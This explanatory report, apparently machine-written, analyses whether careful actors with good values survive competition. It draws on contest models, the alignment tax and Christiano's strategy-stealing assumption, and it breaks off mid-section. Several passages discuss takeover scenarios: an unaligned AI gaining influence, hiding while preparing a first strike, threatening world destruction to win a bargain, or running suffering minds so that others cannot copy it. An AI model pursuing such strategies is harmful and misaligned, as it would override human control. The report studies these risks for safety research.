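# Losing a Share or Losing Everything: What Inefficiency Costs an Actor with Good Values

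## What it means to lose a share or to lose everything

Researchers who study the long-run future, and how artificial intelligence will affect it, often ask whether good values can survive competition. States, companies, and AI systems with the people who direct them all compete for resources. An actor with good values may be at a disadvantage against a rival without scruples, because it spends time on safety tests, refuses to lie or seize other people's property, and keeps people comfortable even when a harsher arrangement would produce more.

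Theorists disagree about how much an actor loses over a very long time if it is slightly less efficient than its rivals. On a share model it ends up with slightly less of the future, while on a winner-take-all model it ends up with almost none. How the actor should behave now depends heavily on which model is right.

Two parties start out equal in wealth, technology and arms, but one of them, the careful party, is less efficient than its rival by a fraction ε, which is its handicap. Two sizes of handicap are enough for most purposes: 1%, which many businesses would hardly notice, and 10%, which most would notice. With no handicap, each party gets half of what is available by symmetry, at least on average. How much of that half does the careful party keep with a handicap?

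### The loss curve

The loss curve plots s(ε), the share of long-run resources that the careful party ends up with, against its handicap, ε. It starts at one half and falls as the handicap grows, and the dispute is about how fast it falls.

In the proportional form, each party's share matches its effective resources. The careful party has 1 − ε for every 1 that its rival has, so

s(ε) = (1 − ε) / (2 − ε).

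A 1% handicap leaves the careful party with 49.7% of the total, and a 10% handicap leaves it with 47.4%. In the step form, its share s is one half when the handicap ε is zero and nothing when ε is above zero, so it loses its whole share whether the handicap is 1% or 10%.

Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes, and economists who study conflict have a convenient formula for them. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed contests in which the ratio of the two sides' success equals the ratio of their efforts raised to a power m. Economists call such a rule a contest success function: it turns the efforts of rivals into their chances of winning or their shares of a prize. If both parties put in the same effort but the careful party's effort counts for only 1 − ε as much, the rule gives

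s(ε) = (1 − ε)^m / (1 + (1 − ε)^m).

The power m sets the steepness. At m = 1 the formula is the proportional form, and as m goes to infinity it becomes the step. Hirshleifer points out that the standard Lanchester equations of military combat are this limiting case, because the side with the larger effective force is certain to win.

| Steepness m | Share left after a 1% handicap | Share left after a 10% handicap |
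|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 49.7% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 26.8% | 0.003% |
| Infinite (step) | 0% | 0% |

For small handicaps, the outcome depends almost entirely on the product of m and ε. When that product is well below 1, the careful party keeps nearly all of its half, and when it exceeds about 5, the careful party keeps less than 1% of the total. Whether a "small" handicap is fatal therefore depends on how small it is. The same contest can fit the share model for a handicap of 1% and the winner-take-all model for a handicap of 10%, as the row for m = 100 nearly does.

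### A lottery for everything

It is a mistake to sort futures into the share model and the winner-take-all model by how they end. The share model may not fit a future in which several powers divide the world, and the winner-take-all model may not fit one in which a single power takes it all.

Suppose the two parties draw lots for the whole future, with chances in proportion to their effective resources, so that one gets everything and the other nothing. A careful party with a 1% handicap has a 49.7% chance of getting everything, so its expected share is 49.7%, exactly what a proportional division would have given it for certain. Either way, the handicap lowers its expected share by a quarter of a percentage point. By contrast, a peaceful division on the curve with m = 10 leaves both parties with something, but a 10% handicap reduces the careful party's share by almost half.

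*Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2018) puts the lottery and the division into one model and finds that they are the same game for risk-neutral contestants, who care only about the average payoff. With a prize of 100 and a moderate amount of luck, each contestant in either version should put in an effort of 34.6 and expect a payoff of 38. If the best performer wins outright, the equilibrium effort rises to 70.7 and the expected payoff falls to zero. In the paper's laboratory experiments, people put more effort into the lottery than into the division and earned less. Since the two have the same expected payoff in the model, anyone who dislikes risk has reason to prefer the division.

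Luck also makes a handicap matter less in a contest that goes to the best performer. The handicap is fatal only when it is large relative to the luck. Cason and colleagues multiply each contestant's effort by a random factor, which in the low-noise version is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. If both parties make the same effort and the careful party's counts for 1% less, its chance of winning works out at 49%. With a 10% handicap it is 40%, a fairly small loss given that the winner takes everything. If the random factor runs only from 0.99 to 1.01, the 1% handicap cuts the chance of winning to about 12%, and the 10% handicap cuts it to zero.

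The measure that matters, then, is the expected share and how sharply it falls as the handicap rises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes a similar view of existential risk. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he said that he draws no bright line around drastic losses and often thinks in terms of "the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost." The strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that a similarly sized group of humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, has a formal relative in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, where the theorems likewise guarantee expected shares and not certain ones. (Treating a half chance of everything as equal to a certain half also assumes that value rises in line with resources, which not every ethical view accepts.)

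### Where the handicap falls

"One percent less efficient" can mean at least five things.

The careful party may lose a fraction ε of its resources at the start and nothing afterwards. It may produce only 1 − ε of what its rival produces from the same inputs, year after year. It may grow more slowly. If the rival grows at 5% a year, the careful party grows at 4.95% with a 1% handicap and 4.5% with a 10% handicap. It may start late, and on a project that takes the rival ten years, a 1% handicap is a delay of about five weeks and a 10% handicap is a delay of a year. Or it may be weaker in a fight, so that each unit of its forces counts for 1 − ε of a rival unit.

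Losing a share and losing everything can turn into one another. If both parties consume what they produce, lower output leaves the ratio between them unchanged, but if they reinvest it, lower output means slower growth and the gap widens every year. A delay is harmless if the rival does nothing irreversible in the meantime. Estimating the loss therefore requires knowing not only ε but also whether the parties reinvest and what the rival does during a delay.

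The most discussed handicap in AI development is the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building an AI system that pursues the intended goals. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page describes the two ends of the range. At the "No Tax" end, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. "Max Tax" means that alignment removes all of the performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none.

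Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Performance taxes are the abilities a model loses through alignment. Development taxes are the researcher time, computing and human feedback used to align it. Time-to-deployment taxes are the wait before an aligned version is ready. In this report's terms, a development tax is mostly incurred once, a performance tax lowers the level of output, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the start.

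Leike's figures for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, are old, but they show how much the three alignment taxes can differ. He guessed that development cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, though his team could later do it in three with existing tools and data. The performance tax was negative for most uses, meaning that alignment improved performance. Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a plain GPT-3 model with 175 billion, although Leike notes that this comparison doesn't account for refusals of legitimate requests.

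Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing that an aligned model needs to catch up. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. On a fixed budget, a tax of T amounts to a handicap of T / (1 + T), so a 100% tax is a 50% handicap and a 10% tax is a handicap of about 9%. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch, but that a tenfold or hundredfold tax might be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, which don't have to compete with rivals. He also warned that if AI systems do the alignment work for their successors, performance taxes could compound from one generation to the next. The handicap on output would then become much more like a handicap on growth.

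Daniel Kokotajlo's post *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) makes the same point about context. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later. Which of these decides who controls the future depends on the kind of contest, and Kokotajlo sketched three scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

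In the scenario he calls FOOM, one AI system improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The finishing date decides nearly everything, so a project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. In "Gradual Economic Takeover", the world economy speeds up over several decades while no single actor holds most of the power. The best combination of cost and performance wins, and 100 days hardly matter. In "Final Conflict", a few factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the quality of their AI advisers matters far more than the price. The loss from a delay therefore depends on the scenario. In FOOM it jumps once a rival finishes first, while in a gradual takeover it stays almost flat as the delay approaches 100 days.

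Kokotajlo also expected luck to matter less over time. Over a long enough period, many designs appear, and small differences in performance and cost can outweigh differences in luck. In the contest with random factors above, this is like averaging over many rounds, which narrows the spread of luck and makes the curve steeper. Slow competition gives a late starter time to catch up, but it makes a small, permanent inefficiency more harmful.

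### What the steepness decides

Suppose the careful party could remove its handicap by dropping its precautions, but would then have a probability q of losing control of its AI and, with it, its entire share. It can expect (1 − q)/2 of the future without precautions and s(ε) with them. If only its own share counts, the precautions are worth keeping whenever q is greater than 1 − 2s(ε).

With a 10% handicap, that threshold is about 5% on the proportional curve, 48% on the curve with m = 10, and 100% on the step curve, where any gamble short of certain disaster is better than falling behind. This calculation assumes that whatever the rival gets is worthless, so a party that thinks its rival's values are tolerable should set the threshold lower. Even so, the same precaution goes from clearly worthwhile on the proportional curve to ruinous on the step curve, though the handicap and the danger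 are the same.

How people behave in a race depends on which curve they believe in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building highly capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and treats as a key issue whether the leader could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. It warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable. On the proportional curve, a party with a 10% handicap would be making a bad bargain by accepting that risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that falling behind changes behaviour even in a game. Lagging participants in its laboratory race tended more towards the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices.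 Players in an idealised experiment are very different from governments and AI companies, but the result is in the direction we would expect from the arithmetic if unsafe choices help a player catch up.

On a share model, a responsible actor can accept a modest alignment tax, giving up a few percent of its share in return for safety. On a winner-take-all model, willingness to accept the tax is not enough, because an actor that does so drops out. The remaining remedies are for researchers to reduce the tax to zero or nearly zero, or for the parties to restrain the competition, for instance by enforcing a common safety standard. Because ε measures one party's inefficiency relative to another's, a standard that burdens both equally puts neither at a disadvantage.

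Restraint is harder to agree on when falling slightly behind could mean losing everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts ordinary competition over productivity, in which firms keep roughly proportional positions, with a race for advanced AI that may be winner-take-all. It observes that an actor who expects to win such a race may rationally prefer it to any agreement that shares the gains. But nobody knows beforehand who will win. The race may also not be winner-take-all if several actors reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery keep any of them from monopolising it.

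## The symmetry argument for proportional loss

The most general argument for the share model is that if both sides can do the same things with the same results, neither can get ahead by using a method the other lacks. This argument requires no theory of growth or war. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, made it precise in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, and Christiano (2019) applied it to competition between humans and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

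### Copying the minority

In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action from the same list. The actions and an unknown fact about the world, X, determine each player's share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if it matters only which actions the players take and not who takes them, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares.

Players can form coalitions, and a coalition's policy is a probability distribution over its members' combined actions, so they can coordinate and randomise together. Taylor wanted to know what a coalition of AI systems could secure even if it had poor beliefs about X, so the theorems concern expected shares that hold whatever X is.

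Theorem 2 covers large coalitions. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares if it knows the other coalitions' policies.

The proof treats everyone outside the coalition as a single minority with at most 1/k of the players. The majority splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of the minority, and any leftover players act arbitrarily. Each group draws its actions from the minority's policy, independently of the other groups. There are then k groups of the same size playing the same policy, so by symmetry they all have the same expected share. Since k equal shares can't add up to more than 1, the minority's expected share is at most 1/k, and the majority gets the rest.

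With 100 players and a minority of one, k is 100. Each of the other 99 separately plays the minority's policy, so all 100 players expect 1% each, and the majority expects 99% in total. If the game has a single winner, the majority has a 99% chance of getting everything and a 1% chance of getting nothing. The majority doesn't need to know anything about X, because the policy it copies already reflects whatever the minority knows about X.

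In the proof, the majority's groups coordinate only internally, on the same scale as the minority does. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but this doesn't undermine the proof because the majority has no overall plan to keep secret.

Copying is harder to define outside a game, because the best way to gather resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has. Taylor therefore suggests treating each action as a way of turning an actor's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but admits that it isn't obvious how to work this out from a rival's policy. A majority also can't copy a rival it hasn't noticed. If the 1% hides while it prepares a first strike, the 99% may know nothing of the policy that the theorem takes as given.

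### More and less than a proportional share

Theorem 2 sets a floor, and Theorem 1 shows that a majority can sometimes get far more. Suppose each of 100 players names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. If a coalition of 51 players picks a number at random and all of them name it, that number is certain to be the most popular. Each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too, so the other 49 players together expect less than 0.1% of the prize. They would expect even less if there were more numbers to choose from.

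This game is symmetric and unit-sum, yet 51% of the players get nearly everything and the other 49% get nearly nothing. So symmetry protects only majorities, and the theorems can't guarantee a minority more than a negligible share, however well it plays.

A majority can also end up with less than its proportional share. In a game for five players, each chooses red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other colour split the money. If all five choose the same colour, nobody pays. Two of the players form a pair and choose different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one. If two of them choose blue and one chooses red, the three blue players pay a dollar each and the two red players collect $1.50 each, which leaves the pair 50 cents up and the trio 50 cents down. If the trio all choose the same colour, they lose $3. Seeing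 the pair's choices first doesn't help the trio.

Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the trio has 60% of the players and gets 50% of the prize. Theorem 2 guarantees only 50%, because 60% lies between 1/2 and 2/3 and so k is 2. In larger versions with more colours, even a coalition just short of two thirds gets no more than half. The trio does no better than half because it has an odd number of players. Among seven players, a coalition of four splits evenly between red and blue and beats the other three.

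So the floor rises in steps, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At 99% the steps are too small to matter, but a bare majority can't assume its share will match its size.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and asks whether humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things they like. By Taylor's argument, they can if they divide into 99 groups that each acquire influence as effectively as the AI.

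However, an AI may know exactly what it wants while humans are still working that out. The assumption is therefore that, whatever strategy the AI uses, a similarly sized group of humans can gain about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power they can decide how to use later.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the theory of two-player board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could open with any move and then follow the same winning strategy. The argument requires only that both players can use the strategy.

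Christiano's reasons for the assumption are informal. He argues that the long-run outcome depends on what is physically possible and on how much weight different preferences carry. People alive today can hardly affect what is physically possible, which depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space a few decades sooner or later would make little difference, because astronomical events take billions of years. Unless they cause extinction, then, people today affect the future mainly by shifting weight between preferences. Much of that weight comes from resources, and an aligned AI can gather resources exactly as an unaligned AI would, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead".

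Other strategies depend on numbers. Someone who prefers to work with people of similar values does better when there are more such people, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but not the reverse. There may also be strategies that nobody else can copy, such as manoeuvring in a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to start from, as long as we then examine how it might fail.

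### How copying can fail

The post lists eleven possible failures. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them by cause. His grouping makes it easier to see which ones resemble a handicap.

Five of the failures arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Christiano considers alignment the most important. If every clever AI that people can build wants to fill the universe with paperclips, building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips. Institutions may pose a similar problem, if large organisations work best when they chase something like short-term metrics. It may be easier to persuade people of a simple ideology than of subtle values. Actors with simple, explicit goals may also coordinate more easily, so that the 1% acts as one efficient coalition while humans fail to form 99 equally efficient ones. Christiano thinks that lotteries, votes and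 a fair division of the proceeds would mostly solve this. Finally, values drift from one generation to the next. A sixteenth-century noble with very particular wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them. Christiano worries less about this, partly because today's values are the product of many such changes.

Human vulnerability accounts for two more. Humans depend on their health and on ecosystems, and an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten both. People can also be manipulated, so if an aligned AI's goal is whatever a certain person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with others or, in the extreme, going into cold storage until the danger has passed, but most would hate to live that way.

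Bargaining and recklessness complicate the symmetry argument because the total is not really fixed. A minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and a majority that wants the world to survive can't make the same threat. Actors who don't mind risking the world can also use productive but dangerous methods that others avoid. Christiano could imagine bargaining being a big problem but thought recklessness probably wasn't one. He also raised the possibility that many civilisations like ours exist in simulations, which would make good strategy very strange but wouldn't obviously favour either side.

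The remaining failure is the easiest to put into numbers: people care about things other than long-run influence. Suppose that the AI invests its entire 1% of resources in the future, while humans invest a tenth of their 99% and consume the rest. Humans then invest 9.9 units for every 1 that the AI invests, so the AI's share of influence comes to

1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2%,

or about 10% in Christiano's rougher figure. The minority's share has grown ninefold, yet the majority still has 91%.

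The majority loses little because it starts out so large. If two parties start equal and one invests a tenth of its resources while the other invests everything, the first ends up with only 9% of the total. If the careful party consumes only 1% or 10% of its resources and its rival consumes nothing, the careful party's share follows the proportional form of the loss curve.

Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage. Once each side has set aside the resources it intends to invest, the game is symmetric again, though the sides start with different amounts, and a majority might recover some of its loss by taxing savers. This is right if the parties divide their resources between consumption and investment only once, but not if humans keep consuming most of their income every year, so that their resources grow more slowly.

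Scruples about how to acquire resources are harder to treat as a single loss. Christiano thought strong scruples would probably violate the assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who lacked them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further, arguing that good values may themselves compete poorly with power-maximising values, under which growth and control are ends in themselves.

### Wei Dai's objections

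Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned Christiano on these points at length in the comments. He objected, among other things, that "assumption" is a misleading name for a research goal. Trying to make the assumption true makes sense only if that isn't too hard and if flexible influence would then get people most of what they want. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, but would welcome a better name for the goal.

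Wei Dai raised a more serious objection about human error. Christiano's approach to safety relies on corrigible AI, which lets its users correct it and stay in control. Dai argued that such an AI will defer to its users even when they are mistaken, and so will do worse than one that applies superhuman planning to a goal. Users may overlook valuable resources, or care less about the long run than they would after more thought. Even a one-time disadvantage of this kind could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

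Christiano shared some of this concern, and worried in particular that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. But he denied that deferring to users means following narrow orders. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, a user could ask it to make money and keep the user in control of the business and its profits. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment, and suspected him of relying on narrow preferences to argue for safety and on broad ones to argue for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were steps in training. He said the AI that people deployed would learn from an even smarter one, which would know everything that unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

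They also disagreed about strategies that humans can't copy. An unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan too subtle for people to observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI wouldn't need to watch its rival, because it could find the plan with the same procedure the rival used. Wei Dai doubted this, since the rival's procedure starts from a fixed long-term goal and a corrigible AI has none. Christiano said that at worst the aligned AI could look for a strategy useful for many different goals.

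Wei Dai replied with the example of chess. A human playing against a superhuman AI may know that the AI is gaining better positions, but can only respond by handing every decision to another AI that plays to win. Christiano had already said that he wouldn't have time to engage much further, and he didn't answer in the thread. The example is a good one, and it suggests that humans can match an AI's strategy only by delegating their own to another AI. Their safety would then depend much more on whether that AI is aligned than on their ability to supervise it.

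An actor with good values might be unable to copy some strategies because they are wicked. Wei Dai suggested that the most efficient way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of suffering minds as subroutines, or that an unaligned AI might do this on purpose so that nobody with a conscience could copy it. Christiano wasn't sure the deliberate version was possible.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that humans with 99% of resources would probably keep them if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another. He was less sure how they would get 99% in the first place. In the scenarios he usually worried about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he expected the AI to end up with most of the resources. Taylor's theorems offer no guarantee to humans who hold only a minority of resources.

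### Whether the total is fixed

Wei Dai's exchange with Christiano was mostly about whether humans can copy an AI. Later debate turned to the unit-sum condition, which fixes the total. In Taylor's proof, each of the majority's groups expects as much as the minority even without this condition, so a 99% majority can always expect at least 99 times as much as the minority. The condition ensures that this is a large amount. Without it, if the minority's strategy is likely to destroy the world, the majority can copy the strategy and keep the same ratio but may end up with nothing.

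A small game shows how concern for the outcome can then become a weakness. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual destruction at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A goes first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise destroys both players. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

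Given the chance, B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and passing only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, and B wins everything without anyone touching the button. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B did about A's, A would have pressed and B would have had no chance of winning. A is no less efficient than B and even has the first move, yet it gives up the entire prize because it would rather lose than risk destroying both. (By its own values, A does get the best result available.)

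Defenders of the assumption accept that such cases exist but doubt that they are typical. They argue that if people have essentially solved alignment, those who care mainly about the long run are competing for a nearly fixed stock of resources, and that it is more useful to track the exceptions than to drop the assumption. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt names one exception, vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the physical state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If vacuum decay can be triggered, an actor with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless others policed that actor wherever it went.

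Wars and races to settle space could also waste a great deal, as critics point out, but waste by itself needn't favour either side. Suppose two players each own half of a galaxy and can use up some of it to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what they spend. In equilibrium, each uses up half of its holdings and gains half of the second galaxy, finishing with 0.75 of a galaxy instead of the whole one it would have had after a peaceful split. If one player's spending counts for 10% less, that player still finishes with 48.2% of what remains. The race destroys a quarter of the two galaxies, but the disadvantage barely changes how the rest is divided. In the button game, by contrast, the danger came from a difference in what the two players were willing to risk.

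### When the copies are slightly worse

Taylor's theorem also assumes that the two sides are equally efficient, because in a symmetric game players who take the same action get the same result. For two parties that start equal, k is 2, so the theorem gives only the starting point of the loss curve, one half each. How fast the curve falls from there depends on how the parties compete.

Suppose a 1% handicap works like a loss of members, so the rival has 100 players and the careful party has 99. In a lottery with one ticket per player, which is a symmetric, unit-sum game, the careful party expects 49.7% of the prize. In the number-naming game, which is also symmetric and unit-sum, the rival is now the majority and the careful party expects less than 0.1%.

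A large majority has more room for error. Take the 99 human groups and one unaligned AI again, and suppose that each group copies the AI's strategy but its effort counts for only 1 − ε as much. If all 100 compete separately under Hirshleifer's contest success function with steepness m, the humans' combined share is

99(1 − ε)^m / (99(1 − ε)^m + 1).

| Steepness m | Humans' share with a 1% handicap | Humans' share with a 10% handicap |
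|---|---|---|
| 1 (proportional) | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| Infinite (step) | 0% | 0% |

At m = 100, a 10% handicap is enough to cancel an advantage of 99 to 1, partly because the humans compete in separate groups, as they do in Taylor's proof. If they pooled their efforts, they would have 89 times the AI's effective strength even with the handicap, and on a steep curve they would win nearly everything. Christiano likewise thinks a large coalition of humans needn't rely on copying, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. A careful party that is only as large as its rival doesn't have this advantage in numbers.

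## A handicap under steady growth

In the mildest form of competition, two equal parties neither fight nor trade. Each reinvests part of what it produces, grows at a steady rate and claims free resources until none are left. Even then, a 10% handicap can shrink the careful party's half by as little as a twentieth or as much as nine tenths, depending on whether the handicap is one-time or ongoing.

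### One payment or many

Suppose both parties grow at the same rate, g, but the careful party first spends a fraction ε of its wealth on making its technology safe. After time t, the rival has e^(gt) for every 1 it started with, and the careful party has (1 − ε)e^(gt). The ratio of the second amount to the first is 1 − ε however much the parties grow, so the careful party's share follows the proportional form of the loss curve.

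If the cost recurs and slows growth, the careful party grows at (1 − ε)g instead. Its size relative to its rival is then

e^((1 − ε)gt) / e^(gt) = e^(−εgt) = G^(−ε),

where G = e^(gt) is the factor by which the rival grows before resources run out. The careful party's share of the total is G^(−ε) / (1 + G^(−ε)).

One possible value for G is the ratio of the Sun's total power output to humanity's present energy use. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, the world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 2 × 10^13 times as much. If G is rounded to 10^13, a 1% handicap leaves the careful party at 10^(−0.13), or 74%, of its rival's size, with about 43% of the total. A 10% handicap leaves it at 10^(−1.3), or 5%, of its rival's size, with about 5% of the total.

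These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows how far growth will go, but they don't depend much on the value of G. Doubling G changes the two shares only to 42% and 4.5%. For small handicaps, growth by a factor of G has nearly the same effect as a contest with steepness m = ln G, which is about 30 here. Making G a thousand times larger adds 7 to the steepness. With G at 10^13, the careful party's growth handicap would have to exceed 15% to leave it with less than 1% of the total.

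Little in history compares with growth on this scale. According to the Energy Institute, the world economy has grown 14-fold and energy demand sixfold in the past 75 years. Over a 14-fold expansion, a 10% handicap on growth would leave the careful party with 43% of the total, and a 1% handicap would leave it with 49.3%. An inefficiency that seemed harmless over those 75 years could still greatly reduce the party's share over a 10^13-fold expansion.

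A handicap on output can also cause a larger handicap on growth, because each party must replace worn-out equipment before it can expand. Suppose the rival invests 10% of its capital every year and half of this goes on replacements, so it grows by 5%. If the careful party produces 10% less from the same capital and invests the same fraction of its output, it invests only 9% of its capital and grows by 4%. Its growth handicap is therefore 20%, and its final share is 0.25% instead of 5%. On the same assumptions, a 1% handicap on output becomes a 2% handicap on growth and leaves a share of 35%.

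The careful party can avoid this by consuming less. With a 10% handicap on output, it keeps up if the fraction of output it invests is about 11% larger than its rival's. The handicap then makes its people poorer along the way but doesn't reduce its share of the long-run future.

### Doublings and delays

A faster takeoff doesn't by itself make a proportional handicap worse, because G^(−ε) doesn't depend on calendar time. Growing by a factor of 10^13 takes about 43 doublings, and a careful party with a 10% growth handicap completes about 39 of them while its rival completes all 43. That leaves the careful party about 20 times smaller than its rival. If the rival grew at 1.7% a year, the rate at which energy supply grew in 2025, the expansion would take about 1,800 years. If the rival doubled every month, it would take less than four years, and the careful party would end up with the same share.

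Faster growth makes a fixed delay worse. If the careful party starts a time d after its rival and then grows just as fast, its size relative to the rival's is 2^(−d/T), where T is the doubling time. A delay of one month leaves it at 94% of its rival's size if economies double yearly, half if they double monthly, and about 5% if they double weekly. The ratio then stays constant because both parties grow at the same rate.

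Faster growth has the opposite effect on a yearly cost. Suppose the careful party spends 1% of its wealth each year on precautions and otherwise grows as fast as its rival. If growth is slow, it pays this cost hundreds of times before resources run out, but if growth is fast, it pays only a few times. The table shows the careful party's final share for different doubling times, with G at 10^13. The doubling times are only illustrative.

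| Doubling time | Time to grow by a factor of 10^13 | Share with growth 10% slower | Share after a one-month delay | Share if 1% of wealth goes on precautions each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 610 years | 4.8% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 43 years | 4.8% | 48.6% | 39.3% |
| 1 month | 3.6 years | 4.8% | 33.3% | 49.1% |
| 1 week | 10 months | 4.8% | 4.7% | 49.8% |

The effect of a precaution depends on whether it speeds up as growth does. A safety test that always takes a month matters little in a slow takeoff but is disastrous in a very fast one. If AI systems do the testing, it may get faster as growth accelerates. Even then, if the careful party has to retest its systems at every doubling, and each test takes 10% as long as the doubling, it grows about 9% slower than its rival and ends up with about 6% of the total, however fast the takeoff is.

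All of these shares assume that whoever arrives first keeps what it claims. If the parties had reserved equal amounts of the Sun's output beforehand, a careful party with a 10% growth handicap would be using its whole portion after 48 of its rival's doubling times instead of 43, and would lose only the use of that output during the delay. The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. A lead widens by itself if growth accelerates, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone can expand beyond the Solar System.

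A one-time loss is permanent only if the smaller party can't grow faster than the larger one. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they can import equipment and techniques that make their workers much more productive. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or end once machines can do all the work. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Trammell also expects the rich to keep earning higher returns than the poor, partly because some of the fastest-growing investments are open only to large investors. If so, the gap left by a one-time loss could widen.

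### Patience

Under steady growth, a small handicap causes only limited damage because the number of doublings is limited. Economists have also studied competition that never ends, where even the slightest difference can lead to total loss.

The earliest of these results concerns patience. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live for ever and differ in how heavily they discount the future. A family saves if the interest rate is above its discount rate and draws down its wealth if the interest rate is below it. Labour is constant, so the interest rate depends only on the amount of capital.

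Ramsey assumed that a finite income is enough to give anyone the greatest possible satisfaction, which he called bliss. In equilibrium, families with discount rates below the interest rate must already have reached bliss, or they would still be increasing their spending. The rest must have fallen to the least they can live on, or they would still be cutting their spending. Society is thus divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

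Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this conjecture for households that can't borrow against their future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. The interest rate equals the most patient household's discount rate, which is too low for anyone else to want to hold capital. The loss curve for ownership of capital is therefore a step, because the second most patient household ends up with no capital whether its discount rate is 1% or 10% higher.

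The loss does take longer when the difference is smaller. Suppose two households face the same interest rate and each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them. The less patient household's consumption then shrinks relative to the other's at a rate equal to the difference between their discount rates. If those rates are 3% and 3.3% a year, the ratio halves about every 230 years, and if they are 3% and 3.03%, about every 2,300 years. In an economy that doubled monthly, the rival would have reached the Sun's output long before either difference mattered. Ramsey thought that even with equal discount rates, an economy might take centuries to reach equilibrium, or might approach it but never quite reach it.

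Wages also soften the loss, since the impatient households in Becker's steady state still earn them. Trammell argues that full automation would remove this protection. At present, extra capital raises wages by making workers more valuable, and lowers interest rates by making each further unit of capital less valuable. If machines can replace workers completely, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and the wealth of those who save more keeps growing relative to everyone else's.

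### Accurate beliefs

Similar results hold for traders with inaccurate beliefs. According to the market selection hypothesis, markets transfer their wealth to traders with accurate beliefs, until the accurate traders hold nearly all of it. The hypothesis is relevant to a party whose scruples or caution stop it from using the best available predictions.

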